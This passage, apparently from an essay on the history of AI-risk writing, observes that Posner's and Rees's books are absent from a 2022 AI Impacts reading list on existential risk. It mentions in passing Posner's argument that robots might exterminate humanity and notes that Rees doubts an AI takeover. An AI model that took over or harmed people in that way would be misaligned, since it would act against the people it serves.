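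The books have also dropped out of the reading lists. In August 2022 the research group AI Impacts (2022) published a list of works that argue that AI is an existential risk. It includes Yudkowsky's chapter from the 2008 volume but nothing by Posner or Rees. Leaving out Rees is reasonable, since he doesn't believe that AI will take over, but Posner had argued in print that robots might exterminate us.
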